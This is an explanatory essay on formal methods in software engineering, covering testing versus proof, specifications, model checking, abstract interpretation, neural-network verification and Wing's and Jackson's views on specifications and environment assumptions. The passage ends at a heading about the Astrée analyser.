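# Formal methods in software engineering and whether they can verify AI systems

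## What are formal methods, and how do learned systems differ from written programs?

Formal methods are techniques that use mathematics to state what a computer system should do and to prove that it does it. Software and hardware engineers still do most checking by running a system on some inputs and examining the output. The idea of formal methods is nearly as old as the stored-program computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (Jeannette Wing, 1990) describes formal methods as mathematically based techniques for describing system properties, and adds that formal verification is impossible without a formal specification. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do.

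These authors all had in mind programs that a person writes line by line. Many of the most capable computer systems of 2026 are learned systems, whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers fitted to data and only in small part from rules a programmer wrote. It is easier to see what a proof consists of for an ordinary program than for a learned system.

### Testing and proof

A test runs the system on one input and compares the output with the right answer, so it establishes only whether the system handles that input correctly. The remaining inputs can be too numerous to test, as Dijkstra (1970) showed in *Notes on Structured Programming* using a single component of his university's computer, a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, performing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The computer would perform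 only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody could tell in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that none are left, a point programmers still repeat.

Testing can sometimes prove the absence of bugs. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that if a function has few enough inputs, one can test them all. One can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a program that is correct for one member of a class is correct for the rest, and test one member of each. Neither method works for most programs.

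Testing a sample of inputs is less reliable for software than it is in much of engineering. A wing that holds under two nearby loads, for example, will very likely hold under a load between them. Rushby (1993) explains why software is different in *Formal Methods and the Certification of Critical Systems*, a report written for US aviation certifiers. A program moves through a succession of discrete states, and one small change in the input can send it down a different branch, so there is little reason to expect an untested run to resemble a tested one.

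A proof covers every allowed input. Rushby gives the example of a program that computes whole-number square roots. For any integer x from 0 to 2¹⁶ − 1, it produces an integer y such that y² ≤ x < (y + 1)². A finite argument can establish this for all 65,536 inputs, or for infinitely many, typically by induction, which means showing that a statement holds at the start of a computation and that if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. Rushby suggests reading "proof" as "logical calculation" to avoid taking it to mean complete certainty. People can make mistakes in the calculation, describe the real world incorrectly, or specify the wrong requirement.

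Unlike testing, proof also requires looking at a system's internal structure. Dijkstra argued that as long as we treat the multiplier as a black box, we can only test samples of its behavior. How convincingly anyone can establish correctness depends on the internal structure, so Dijkstra made it part of the programmer's job to structure a program so that others can see why it works.

### Three families of technique, and a limit on all of them

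Deductive proof is the most direct of the three. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if condition P holds before program Q runs, and Q finishes, then R holds afterwards. Hoare gave a rule for each kind of statement, such as an assignment or a loop, so that a claim about the whole program follows from claims about its lines. Somebody still has to find the main ideas of the proof, but a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle in which people write proofs, can check each step mechanically.

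In model checking, a tool examines every state that a model of the system can reach. For example, two traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, have nine possible combinations. The tool follows every permitted change from the starting combination to check whether both lights can ever be green at once. This method needs a finite model, which according to Rushby is often a simplified version of the real system. Large models are also difficult to check, because each on-off switch that an engineer adds can double the number of states.

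Abstract interpretation approximates the values a program can produce. According to teaching slides from Université Grenoble Alpes, the tool computes, for each variable at each point in the program, a set that is guaranteed to include every value the variable can have there and may include others. If no value in the set is harmful, the program is safe at that point. Because the set may include values that never occur, the tool sometimes gives false warnings. For example, if x lies between 0 and 10 and the tool tracks only ranges, it computes x − x as something between −10 and 10 and warns that the result may be negative, although it is always zero.

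A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system satisfies a specification. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question users give it. A counterexample is an input on which the system violates the specification. A false alarm is a warning about a violation that no input can cause, like the one about x − x. A tool that raises false alarms can be sound, but it is not complete.

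Wayne gives a more realistic example of a false alarm, using a program that looks up x in a list and returns the element before it. The verifier Dafny caught a real bug, which occurs when x is the first element. After the bug was fixed, Dafny warned that the list might be empty, which is impossible because the program has already found x in it. Wayne concludes that testing is more robust, since a little testing may find a real bug but a little verification achieves almost nothing. This seems right for everyday software, but it is less persuasive where a single rare input can cause serious damage.

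No verifier can be sound and complete for every program and every property. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for all programs, any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a given program ever returns a negative number. Then one could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and returns −1 if the verdict is "never negative" and 1 if the verdict is "sometimes negative". Either verdict would be wrong about this program, so the checker cannot exist.

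The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but many particular programs can still be verified. A verifier can return "unknown" on the hard cases, engineers can use only finite models, and programmers can add hints to the code that make a proof possible.

### One program, proved and then broken

For example, a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number x returns x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. Its specification is that the result is never negative.

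The proof has two cases. If x ≥ 0, the program returns x, which is not negative. If x < 0, it returns −x, and changing the sign of a negative number gives a positive one. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the property holds for all of them.

The claim is false on a 32-bit machine. Half of the 2³² possible bit patterns represent negative numbers and zero takes one of the rest, so the range runs from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. For x = −2³¹, the correct answer is 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648, which is one too large to fit. In the usual wrap-around arithmetic, the machine subtracts 2³² from it and gets −2³¹, so the program returns its own input, a negative number.

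Neither case contains a slip. In mathematics, where the integers are unlimited, changing the sign of a negative number does give a positive one, but no machine has unlimited integers. Hoare had already seen this problem, and listed three things a machine might do when a result is too large: never complete the operation, return the largest number it has, or wrap around. For the absolute-value program, the first gives no answer, the second gives an answer that is wrong by one but not negative, and the third gives a negative answer, which breaks the specification. Hoare warned that a proof that relies on one of these rules might not hold on a machine that follows another.

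Working programmers run into this. Java's standard absolute-value function behaves exactly as described, but OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* proposed a safer alternative for Java 15 because one case is easily overlooked. Another example is binary search, the standard way to look something up in a sorted list. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that a version Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in a well-known 1986 textbook contained a bug that went undetected for two decades. The program finds the middle of a range by adding two positions and halving the sum. In a list of about a billion entries or more, the sum can overflow and turn negative. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

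The absolute-value function is a common teaching example for Frama-C, a set of tools for checking C programs. In *Specification and Proof of Programs with Frama-C*, Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013) show that the proof fails because negating −2³¹ causes an overflow. They fix it by requiring x to be greater than −2³¹, which the caller must then guarantee. In *Deductive Program Verification with Frama-C*, Frade runs another Frama-C tool on the same code without the overflow checks. It proves all three of its goals but warns that guards against run-time errors are missing. The results differ because the two proofs make different assumptions about overflow. The most useful result comes from a smaller verifier, CppVerify, which rejects the unrestricted function and reports −2³¹ as a counterexample, as shown in its manual page *Your first verified function*.

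Rushby states the general form of such results: the assumptions imply that the design implies the requirements. An assumption about the world outside the program is called an environment assumption. If it is false, the proof does not guarantee that the program meets its requirements.

In this example, a million random tests would have only about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad input. But a computer running ten million tests a second could try all 4.3 billion inputs in about seven minutes and would be certain to find it. Trying every input to a function of two such numbers would take more than 50,000 years at the same rate.

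The specification "never negative" is itself too weak, because a program that returns 7 for every input also satisfies it. Kosmatov and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a function that should return the larger of x and y. Their first specification requires only that the result be at least as large as each, so a program that always returns the largest number the machine can store passes the proof. The specification must also require that the result equal x or y.

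### What training produces

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each possible label. The network consists of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and adds a constant to each sum. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) writes this as y = Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. Between these steps, the network applies a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without a non-linear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

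Programmers write the training procedure and choose the number and shape of the network's layers, but they don't set the weights by hand. The weights usually start out random. The procedure then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network's behavior depends on the weights it learns from the data.

A language model is a network, usually a very large one, that works on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The network then gives each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris". To produce a reply, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

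A trained network is therefore an exact mathematical object, as much as any program is. A very small one can compute absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose that training has come close to this without quite reaching it, and has produced

f(x) = ReLU(0.98x) + ReLU(−1.03x) − 0.01.

Tests at 1, −1, 5 and −5 give 0.97, 1.02, 4.89 and 5.14, which are all positive and roughly right. We can still reason through the same two cases as before. For x ≥ 0 the output is 0.98x − 0.01, which equals −0.01 at x = 0, a counterexample to the claim that the output is never negative. If the last constant had been +0.01, checking the same two cases would have proved the claim for every real number x.

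Vorobyov and Ilyushin state the verification problem for neural networks just as one would for a program: for every input in an allowed set, the output must have a given property, and the verifier searches for a counterexample. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, at least for a fixed network of ReLU layers, because such a network always finishes after the same number of steps. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each ReLU can be on or off, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many combinations never occur, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known complete method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

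In one respect, networks are easier to test than programs. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its input, so a test gives some information about nearby inputs. The more steeply the output can change, the closer those inputs must be, and in a large network it can change very steeply.

The larger difference is that the written program splits into two cases for a reason: the programmer knew that negative numbers need different treatment, and the proof follows that reasoning. The data and the training procedure made a weight 0.98 instead of 1, and no one had a comparable reason for choosing that value. Anyone who has the network can read every weight, so it is not a black box in Dijkstra's sense, but nobody has given it the useful structure that Dijkstra wanted a proof to rest on.

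The specification is usually missing too. Absolute value has an agreed definition, but no one has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, or for which replies to an arbitrary question are honest and helpful. This is much of the reason engineers train systems for such tasks on examples. Like a set of tests, the examples give the right answer only for the inputs they contain.

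## What does it mean for a system to satisfy a specification?

A proof of correctness shows that a system satisfies a specification, so it first needs a definition of "satisfies". Much of Wing's 1990 tutorial concerns this relation. Its central definitions come from Wing's earlier work with John Guttag and Jim Horning, and they are general enough to cover grammars, hardware and neural networks, though Wing did not discuss neural networks.

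### The three parts of a specification language

Wing defines a formal specification language as a triple ⟨Syn, Sem, Sat⟩. Syn, the syntactic domain, is the set of sentences that the language's grammar allows. Sem, the semantic domain, is the set of objects those sentences describe. Sat, the satisfies relation, is the set of pairs (syn, sem) in which the object sem meets the sentence syn. In each such pair, syn is a specification of sem, and Wing calls sem a specificand of syn. The specificand set of a specification contains every object that meets it.

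Wing's simplest example is Backus-Naur form, a notation for writing grammars. Suppose a grammar has two rules: a digit is one of the characters 0 to 9, and a number is either a digit or a digit followed by a number. The string 407 satisfies this grammar because the rules generate it, but 4x7 does not because x is not a digit. Syn is the set of grammars, Sem is the set of strings, and Sat holds between a grammar and each string it generates. The specificand set of this grammar is the set of all strings of one or more digits.

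When the objects in Sem are programs, a program prog is correct with respect to a specification spec if and only if Sat(spec, prog) holds. So no program is correct or incorrect by itself. The program that always returns 7 is correct with respect to "the result is never negative" but not with respect to "the result is the absolute value of the input". Correctness also depends on the choice of Sem. The absolute-value program that fails for −2³¹ is correct if Sem consists of programs on unlimited integers, but incorrect if Sem consists of programs on 32-bit integers.

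A specification need not be something a computer can run. Wing points out that one may write "for every x in A there is a y in B such that P holds of x and y" even if A and B are infinite. Programs are already formal objects, so Wing concludes that programmers cannot avoid formal methods and can only choose whether to make the requirements formal as well. This stretches the term "formal methods" a little, since most programmers never prove anything about their code, but it does make clear that the extra work is in formalizing the requirements.

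The triple does not require a person to have written the objects in Sem. The small network that approximates absolute value fails to satisfy "the output is never negative" in the same sense that a faulty program would. When a learned system lacks a specification, the missing element belongs to Syn. Wing discussed learned systems in a 2021 article on trustworthy AI.

### Behaviour and structure

An engineer may care about what a program computes, how its parts fit together, or both. Wing handles this with a semantic abstraction function α: Sem → 2^Sem, where 2^Sem is the set of all subsets of Sem. The function maps each program to the class of programs that look the same from a chosen point of view. A program satisfies a specification if its class does. In symbols, Sat(spec, prog) = ASat(spec, α(prog)), where ASat is the abstract satisfies relation between specifications and classes.

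Suppose two programs belong to the same class whenever they return the same output for every input. A fast sorting program and a slow one are then in the same class, so a specification defined on these classes cannot distinguish them. If response time is part of the required behaviour, the two programs must be in different classes. Wing remarks that if a system has a deadline, correct answers that arrive late are as unacceptable as incorrect answers that arrive on time.

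Wing's example is a library of modules in the programming language Ada. A behavioural specification, perhaps a formula in logic, picks out all procedures that sort arrays. A structural specification, perhaps a diagram of which procedures call which, picks out all procedures that call functions on a programmer-defined type E. A procedure that sorts arrays of E values might satisfy both. Neither specification implies the other, and two systems with the same structure can behave quite differently.

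### Ambiguous, inconsistent, incomplete, biased

Wing calls a specification unambiguous if Sat maps it to exactly one specificand set. Taken literally, this definition makes every specification in a language with a fixed satisfies relation unambiguous, because the relation determines the set. The definition is more useful for deciding which languages count as formal. English is not formal, since people can read one sentence in several ways, and neither is a diagram notation in which an arrow can have two meanings.

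A specification is consistent if its specificand set is not empty. "Put the list in increasing order and leave it unchanged" is inconsistent for a program that has to handle every list, because an unsorted list would have to change. Consistency also depends on Sem. A mathematical function can satisfy "Decide, for any program, whether it ever returns a negative number", but by Rice's theorem no program can, so the specificand set is empty if Sem contains only programs.

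Wing considers it normal for specifications to be incomplete. Specifiers leave some things open to give the implementer freedom, they cannot foresee every situation, and they usually work with unfinished drafts. *Hints to Specifiers*, a later paper Wing wrote for students, gives an example of deliberate incompleteness in which an operation called choose must return a member of a non-empty set, but the specification leaves open which one.

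The opposite fault is implementation bias, which means specifying properties that nobody can observe from outside. For example, a specification of a set might include the order in which elements were added, even though users of the set can't see that order. This makes the specification easier to satisfy with an ordered list than with a hash table, which scatters elements for quick access.

A sorting program illustrates these definitions. Suppose the specification is "the output is in increasing order". It is unambiguous, and it is consistent because any ordinary sorting program satisfies it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list also satisfies it, since an empty list has no items out of order, so that program is correct by Wing's definition. The specification is unintentionally incomplete. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and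 names the missing condition, that the output must contain the same items as the input. That condition must also account for duplicates. A program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 keeps every value but loses a copy, so the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with each item appearing as often as before.

Wing's paper for students shows similar gaps in specifications of set operations. If an operation inserts x into a set s, requiring only that x be in the new set s′ would allow the other elements of s to disappear. If an operation removes some element x from s and returns it, requiring only that s′ = s − {x} is also too weak, because a program could leave s unchanged and return an arbitrary value that was never in it. Adding the condition x ∈ s fixes this.

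People can look for such gaps before any program exists. Most formal methods include rules of inference for deriving consequences that the specification does not state outright. Wing suggests that if someone can prove a surprising result, the specification may be wrong. Failing to prove an expected result can be just as informative. Anyone who tried to prove from "the output is in increasing order" that the output is as long as the input would get stuck, and would probably soon see that the specification doesn't constrain the output's length.

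### A symbol table in Z

A symbol table stores a value for each of a number of keys. A compiler, for example, can use one to record the type of each variable. Wing specifies a symbol table in Z, a formal method based on set theory. The state of the table is a partial mapping from keys to values, which means that each key has at most one value and some keys may have none. Z calls the set of all such tables ST. The operation that adds an entry looks like this, with the layout slightly simplified:

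```
INSERT
    st, st′ : ST
    k : KEY
    v : VAL
    ----------------------
    k ∉ dom(st)  ∧
    st′ = st ∪ {k ↦ v}
```

The lines above the rule introduce the variables. By convention, st is the table before the operation and st′ is the table after it, while k and v are the key and value to add.

The lines below the rule are the conditions. dom(st) is the set of keys that already have a value, so k ∉ dom(st) means k is new. The last line requires the new table to equal the old one plus a single pair that links k to v. If st is {a ↦ 1}, k is b and v is 2, then st′ must be {a ↦ 1, b ↦ 2}. Programmers often find it hard to get used to reading the equals sign as a claim about two states, not an instruction to store something. Because the equation specifies all of st′, a program cannot satisfy it by adding the new pair and wiping the rest.

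The condition that k is new also keeps the last line meaningful. If k = a and v = 2, the union would be {a ↦ 1, a ↦ 2}. This union maps a to two values, so it is not a partial mapping, and no table in ST could equal it.

INIT requires st′ = { }. LOOKUP requires that k be in the table, returns v′ = st(k), and leaves the table unchanged (st′ = st). Without that last condition, a program could return the right value but change the table, and still satisfy the specification. DELETE also requires that k be in the table, and removes the pair for k.

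A program that erases the entire table whenever it receives a duplicate key satisfies INSERT, even though INSERT joins its two conditions with "and", which looks like a prohibition. Wing's *Hints to Specifiers* distinguishes two readings of a precondition. If it is a guard, the operation takes place only if the condition holds. If it is a disclaimer, the specification has the form pre ⇒ post, and when the precondition fails the operation may do anything, including run forever. According to a footnote in the paper, Z specifiers write the conjunction but mean the implication, with a precondition that may have to be calculated. To rule out the program that erases the table, the specifier writes a second schema for the error case and joins the two with "or".

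Wing's 1990 article repeats the example in two other formal methods. The version in VDM, the Vienna Development Method, is nearly the same, but it puts preconditions and postconditions in separate clauses and marks each operation as reading or writing the table. LOOKUP only reads, so it does not need the line st′ = st.

A Larch specification has two tiers. One is an interface, where each operation has a "requires" clause, an "ensures" clause and a list of what it may modify. The other defines the vocabulary of the interface by equations, such as

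find(add(s, k, v), k₁) = v if k = k₁, and find(s, k₁) otherwise.

If one adds a value for k to the table s and then looks up k₁, the result is the new value if the two keys are the same, and otherwise whatever s held for k₁ before. A specifier who uses Z or VDM can rely on the general properties of mappings without having to state them, for example that the order of inserting two different keys makes no difference. In Larch, somebody has to supply the equations that imply such facts, though a library of common ones helps, but specifiers have no built-in vocabulary to learn.

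Wing classes VDM as model-oriented, because the specifier builds a model of the system from sets and functions, and Larch as property-oriented, because the specifier lists properties the system must have. Van Lamsweerde (2000), surveying the field a decade later in *Formal Specification*, avoids this division as confusing, arguing that for large systems each approach ends up involving the other. The symbol table partly supports that view, since Wing notes that the Larch interface looks much like the Z and VDM versions.

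### A buffer in temporal logic

Each symbol-table operation finishes and leaves a new state behind. Other systems run indefinitely, so their specifications have to describe the order of events. Wing's example is an unbounded buffer, which accepts messages on a left channel and delivers them on a right channel in order of arrival.

The notation is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □P means that P holds in all future states, ◇P means that it holds in some future state, and further operators refer to the past. The objects in Sem are now sequences of events, such as ⟨left!m⟩, the event of placing message m on the left channel. Wing gives four numbered formulas, which are easier to discuss with names:

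| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Origin | If m comes out on the right, m went in on the left earlier. |
| Order | If m comes out after m′ has come out, then m went in after m′ had gone in. |
| Uniqueness | If m goes in after m′ has gone in, then m and m′ are different messages. |
| Delivery | If m goes in, m eventually comes out. |

Delivery, for instance, is ⟨left!m⟩ ⇒ ◇⟨right!m⟩.

Origin and Order are safety properties, which Wing describes as "nothing bad ever happens". Delivery is a liveness property, meaning "something good eventually happens". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both precisely. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation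 can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property X, call the beginning of a run hopeless if no continuation of it belongs to X. "The run never has a hopeless beginning" is a safety property. "The run belongs to X or has a hopeless beginning" is a liveness property, because a beginning that is not hopeless has a continuation in X, and every continuation of a hopeless one has a hopeless beginning. The runs with both properties are exactly those in X. For ordinary programs, Hoare's P {Q} R is the safety part of correctness, since it requires a correct result only if Q finishes, and the claim that Q finishes is the liveness part.

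Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

A buffer that never delivers anything satisfies both Origin and Order, just as the empty list satisfies "the output is in increasing order", so the specification needs Delivery. But Delivery sets no deadline. A buffer that has held a message for a year has not yet violated it, and no finite test could show a violation. Van Lamsweerde thought that specifiers usually care about time limits, and those who do need a temporal logic that can express them.

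Uniqueness is an environment assumption, which means it constrains whoever sends the messages, not the buffer. Suppose we drop it, and the message "pay Ann £10" goes in twice and then comes out fifty times. Origin holds because the message went in earlier. Order holds because, when m and m′ are the same message, it requires only that the message went in at least twice. Delivery holds too. All three conditions also hold if the message comes out only once, after both arrivals, because that one delivery counts for both. So without Uniqueness, the specification accepts a buffer that leaves Ann with £500 and one that leaves her with £10, when she should have received £20.

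Wing mentions the duplicates and calls the Uniqueness assumption essential. If no message goes in twice, then by Order no message can come out twice. Senders can make the assumption true by numbering their messages.

The assumption compensates for a limit of the notation. Koymans (1989), in *Specifying message passing systems requires extending temporal logic*, proved that first-order temporal logic, even with operators for both past and future, cannot express this kind of message passing, because it has no way to pair each delivered message with a unique accepted one. An axiom that accepted messages are uniquely identifiable removes the difficulty. Another solution is to use a richer notation, such as CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), in which Wing also specifies the buffer. The safety condition there is that the sequence of messages out is always an initial segment of the sequence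 of messages in. This condition compares whole histories position by position, so senders can send any messages, including repeats.

### Assumptions about the environment

In Wing's list Uniqueness stands beside the other three formulas, and nothing in the notation marks it as somebody else's responsibility. Wing's general form for a specification makes the division explicit:

Environment ⇒ System

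If the environment meets the condition Environment, then the system behaves as System describes. If the environment does not meet it, the specification allows the system to behave in any way. A specifier can place constraints on the system but can only make assumptions about its environment.

An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so if a specifier accidentally assumed two things that cannot both be true, every system would satisfy the specification. A verifier could then prove any system correct. It therefore makes sense to read a proof's assumptions before its conclusion.

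For a single procedure, leaving assumptions unstated is often harmless, because the programming language fixes most of the environment. A specifier can assume, for example, that the compiler has checked the types of the arguments. For large systems, Wing recommends stating as many assumptions as possible, and complains that specifiers too often forget to do so. Formal models cannot capture some things, including human error, lightning and earthquakes. For these, Wing suggests hazard analysis, which identifies the components where a failure would be dangerous, so that engineers can apply formal methods to those components.

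### From wishes to text, and from the world to a model

Wing describes two further boundaries between mathematics and the real world. One lies between what a customer wants and the formal text. A specifier drafts the text, discusses its implications with the customer and revises it, but no proof can show that the result matches what the customer wants. A faithful specification will contain any contradictions in the customer's wishes, and if the specifier has misunderstood those wishes, the specification will state the misunderstanding precisely. Van Lamsweerde adds that even a finished specification depends on informal language, because someone has to explain what each formal term refers to, and an explanation in another formal language would raise the same question.

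Language models now write specifications too, and they make predictable mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which evaluates model-written specifications for the Rust verifier Verus, describes a problem in which the two numbers in each pair must have no common factor above 1. One model's specification required only that they not both be even, so it accepted the pair (3, 6). On another problem, a model wrote such a complicated condition that it excluded correct solutions. In Wing's terms, the specificand set was too large in the first case and too small in the second. People make these mistakes as well. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that trivial programs could satisfy a handful of the specifications in its collection, in some cases because human authors had left the specifications incomplete.

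A verifier cannot catch such errors, because its only inputs are the program and the specification. Amster and colleagues built a benchmark that includes 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of an English requirement and a specification in the language Dafny, and Dafny's verifier passes all 182. Their tool, claimcheck, uses one language model to translate the specification back into English without access to the requirement, and a second model to compare the two English texts. Averaged over matching and mismatched pairs, it classifies 88 to 93 percent correctly, depending on the formal language, compared with 80 to 84 percent for a single model that reads the requirement and the specification together. Wing's article mentions a program from the 1980s that similarly translated formal specifications into restricted English so that people could check them. Claimcheck is useful for review, but it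 is wrong on about one pair in ten and does not prove that a specification matches its requirement.

The other boundary lies between the real world and an abstract model of it. For instance, a specification may use real arithmetic, but a computer cannot represent every real number. The proof about absolute value failed at this boundary because it assumed unlimited integers. Wing notes that all engineers and applied mathematicians face the same problem. The software engineer Michael Jackson later wrote about the nonformal world that a system has to work in.

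### What Wing claimed in 1990

Wing made fairly modest claims for the methods of the time. They could expose many, but not all, of the deficiencies in informal requirements, reveal mismatches between a specification and a program, and find errors in existing systems. People had used them to specify medium-sized systems such as microprocessors, oscilloscopes, operating-system kernels and distributed databases. Some of these exercises found serious bugs, unnoticed for years, in published algorithms and circuit designs. Wing expected people to completely verify only the smaller, critical pieces of a system, and thought that the greatest benefit often came from writing the specification, because it forces people to understand what they are building. Wing supported these claims with examples, but did not count the bugs or compare the cost with that of testing.

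Most methods could describe what a system computes, but not how reliable, safe or fast it is, or how people would use it. Researchers still had to show that the techniques worked on large, real systems. They also needed better tools, ways to combine methods, libraries of reusable specifications, a way to fit formal methods into ordinary development, and more people who knew how to use them. Ten years later, van Lamsweerde reported that industrial use was growing steadily but still limited, and judged that a correct specification is probably as hard to write as a correct program.

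## What does it take to use formal methods in engineering?

In 1990 Wing thought researchers still had to show that formal methods worked on large, real systems. Eighteen years later, *Software Engineering and Formal Methods* (Hinchey, Jackson and colleagues, 2008) returned to the subject in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. Most of this six-page practice article consists of three short pieces developed from keynote talks at a 2007 conference in London. Michael Jackson writes about engineering, Patrick Cousot about abstract interpretation, and Byron Cook about programs that do several things at once. The other authors are Mike Hinchey, Jonathan Bowen and Tiziana Margaria. The article is not a systematic review, and Cousot and Cook mostly describe methods they helped to invent.

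### A formal program in a nonformal world

Jackson describes a mismatch between programs and the world they act on. A running program is very nearly a formal system, because in all but the most critical cases engineers can assume that the computer does what the program text means. The world contains people, weather and machinery, which are much less predictable. A designer has to work from a formal model of that world, and the program always behaves as if the model were true. When the world differs from the model, the system fails in some way.

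Suppose the designer of a lift controller assumes that a sensor closes whenever the lift reaches a floor. If the sensor sticks, the controller can no longer track the lift's position. The designer can add another sensor and assume only that the two never fail together, but one lightning strike might destroy both. Jackson argues that fault tolerance weakens a model's assumptions without removing them, so the weaker assumptions can still turn out to be false.

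Jackson (2008), in *Automated software engineering*, retells a fatal case of this kind of gap. US soldiers used a satellite-navigation device to direct missiles. One user entered a target, saw the low-battery light, changed the battery and fired. Changing the battery had restarted the device and reset the target to the device's own location, so the missile hit the user's position. Jackson thinks the designers had considered each event separately but never this sequence. A proof that each operation met its own specification might well have succeeded.

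Wing had already said that a specifier can only make assumptions about the environment. The engineer must then decide which assumptions are safe, and the world can go wrong in endless ways. Jackson's answer is normal design, a term from the aeronautical engineer W. G. Vincenti for design in which engineers know from the start how a device works and what features it usually has. Family cars from different manufacturers are so alike because their designers all follow the current normal design. From normal design, engineers also know which departures from the model are too unlikely to matter, which the usual layout already handles, and which need explicit calculation.

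In radical design, engineers are building a kind of device that nobody has built before, and they may not know how to arrange it or even how it works. Jackson considers this acceptable for experiments but not where people must depend on the result. Moving from radical to normal design takes a lasting community of specialists with its own laboratories, journals and conferences. It also takes talented engineers who spend their whole careers on one class of product. Software has plenty of specialists in techniques, such as model checking, and in components, such as compilers. Jackson wants many more specialists in narrow classes of finished products, but declines to predict which classes.

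The argument about models is convincing, since a finite description of the world must leave things out. The case for specialisation is weaker, because it rests on an analogy with cars and aircraft. Jackson concludes that only the product-oriented specialist can achieve dependability, but gives no example of a kind of software that became more dependable after its engineers specialised. Building products on large language models still looks like radical design by Jackson's standard in 2026, because engineers have no long-established knowledge of which language model failures they can ignore.

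### Proofs on a simplified description

Cousot explains how a computer can automatically prove properties of a large program. The proof needs a semantics, a formal model of everything the program can do. One common choice is the set of the program's possible runs, which Cousot calls traces. If B is this set and P is the set of runs the specification allows, the program satisfies the specification when B ⊆ P.

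B is usually far too large or complicated to compute. Abstract interpretation replaces it with a larger set B⁺ that is easier to describe, called an overapproximation, and if necessary replaces P with a smaller set P⁻. If the analyser can show that B⁺ ⊆ P⁻, then

B ⊆ B⁺ ⊆ P⁻ ⊆ P,

and the program satisfies the specification. The method is sound because B⁺ leaves out no real behaviour. If part of B⁺ lies outside P⁻, the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false.

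An analyser's abstract domain is the set of simplified descriptions it can use. In the interval domain, a description gives each variable a lower and an upper limit. An abstraction function turns the set {1, 3, 8} into [1, 8], and a concretization function turns [1, 8] into the set of all whole numbers from 1 to 8. Converting the set to an interval and back therefore adds 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and extra values like these cause false alarms. Cousot calls one function the inverse of the other, which is a little loose because of these additions.

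To analyse a subtraction, the analyser applies the rule

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

since the smallest possible difference comes from the smallest first number and the largest second one. This rule is behind the earlier false alarm about x − x. For x in [0, 10] it gives [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10], which would be the right answer for two unrelated numbers between 0 and 10. The interval domain does not record that both terms are the same variable.

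In this case the analyser can simplify the expression first, because x − x is always 0. That doesn't work if the program sets y to x and computes x − y several lines later. The analyser then needs a domain that relates variables to each other. *The Octagon Abstract Domain* describes one that records constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. After the program sets y to x, the analyser records x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0, so x − y can only be 0. Octagons are more precise than intervals and require less computation than polyhedra, which allow any linear inequality.

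When an analyser slightly overestimates a variable's range, the error can grow large in a loop. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) gives an example in which x lies in [0, 1] and the program replaces it with x − 0.2x. The new value lies in [0, 0.8], but interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 1]. If the program repeats this step, the true value shrinks by a fifth each time, while the computed interval grows 20 percent wider. After about 490 passes the interval exceeds the largest number that fits in the usual 32-bit format, so the analyser would warn of overflow even though x is approaching zero.

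Flight-control loops run for much longer than 490 passes, and following each pass would be slow. The analyser instead looks for an interval that another pass cannot leave. Suppose x starts at 0 and each pass replaces it with 0.9x + 35. The upper limit goes from 35 to 66.5 to 94.85 and approaches 350 without reaching it. To avoid calculating endlessly, the analyser uses widening, which means it jumps to a larger interval and checks whether that is large enough. The simplest widening jumps straight to infinity, which would cause a false alarm here. The analyser of Blanchet and colleagues tries a list of thresholds first. With thresholds of 100 and 1,000, it would try [0, 100], but 0.9 × 100 + 35 is 125, which is outside. It would then try [0, 1,000], and 0.9 × 1,000 + 35 is 935, so x can never leave that interval. The bound is nearly three times the true limit, but it is low enough to rule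 out overflow.

### What made Astrée usable

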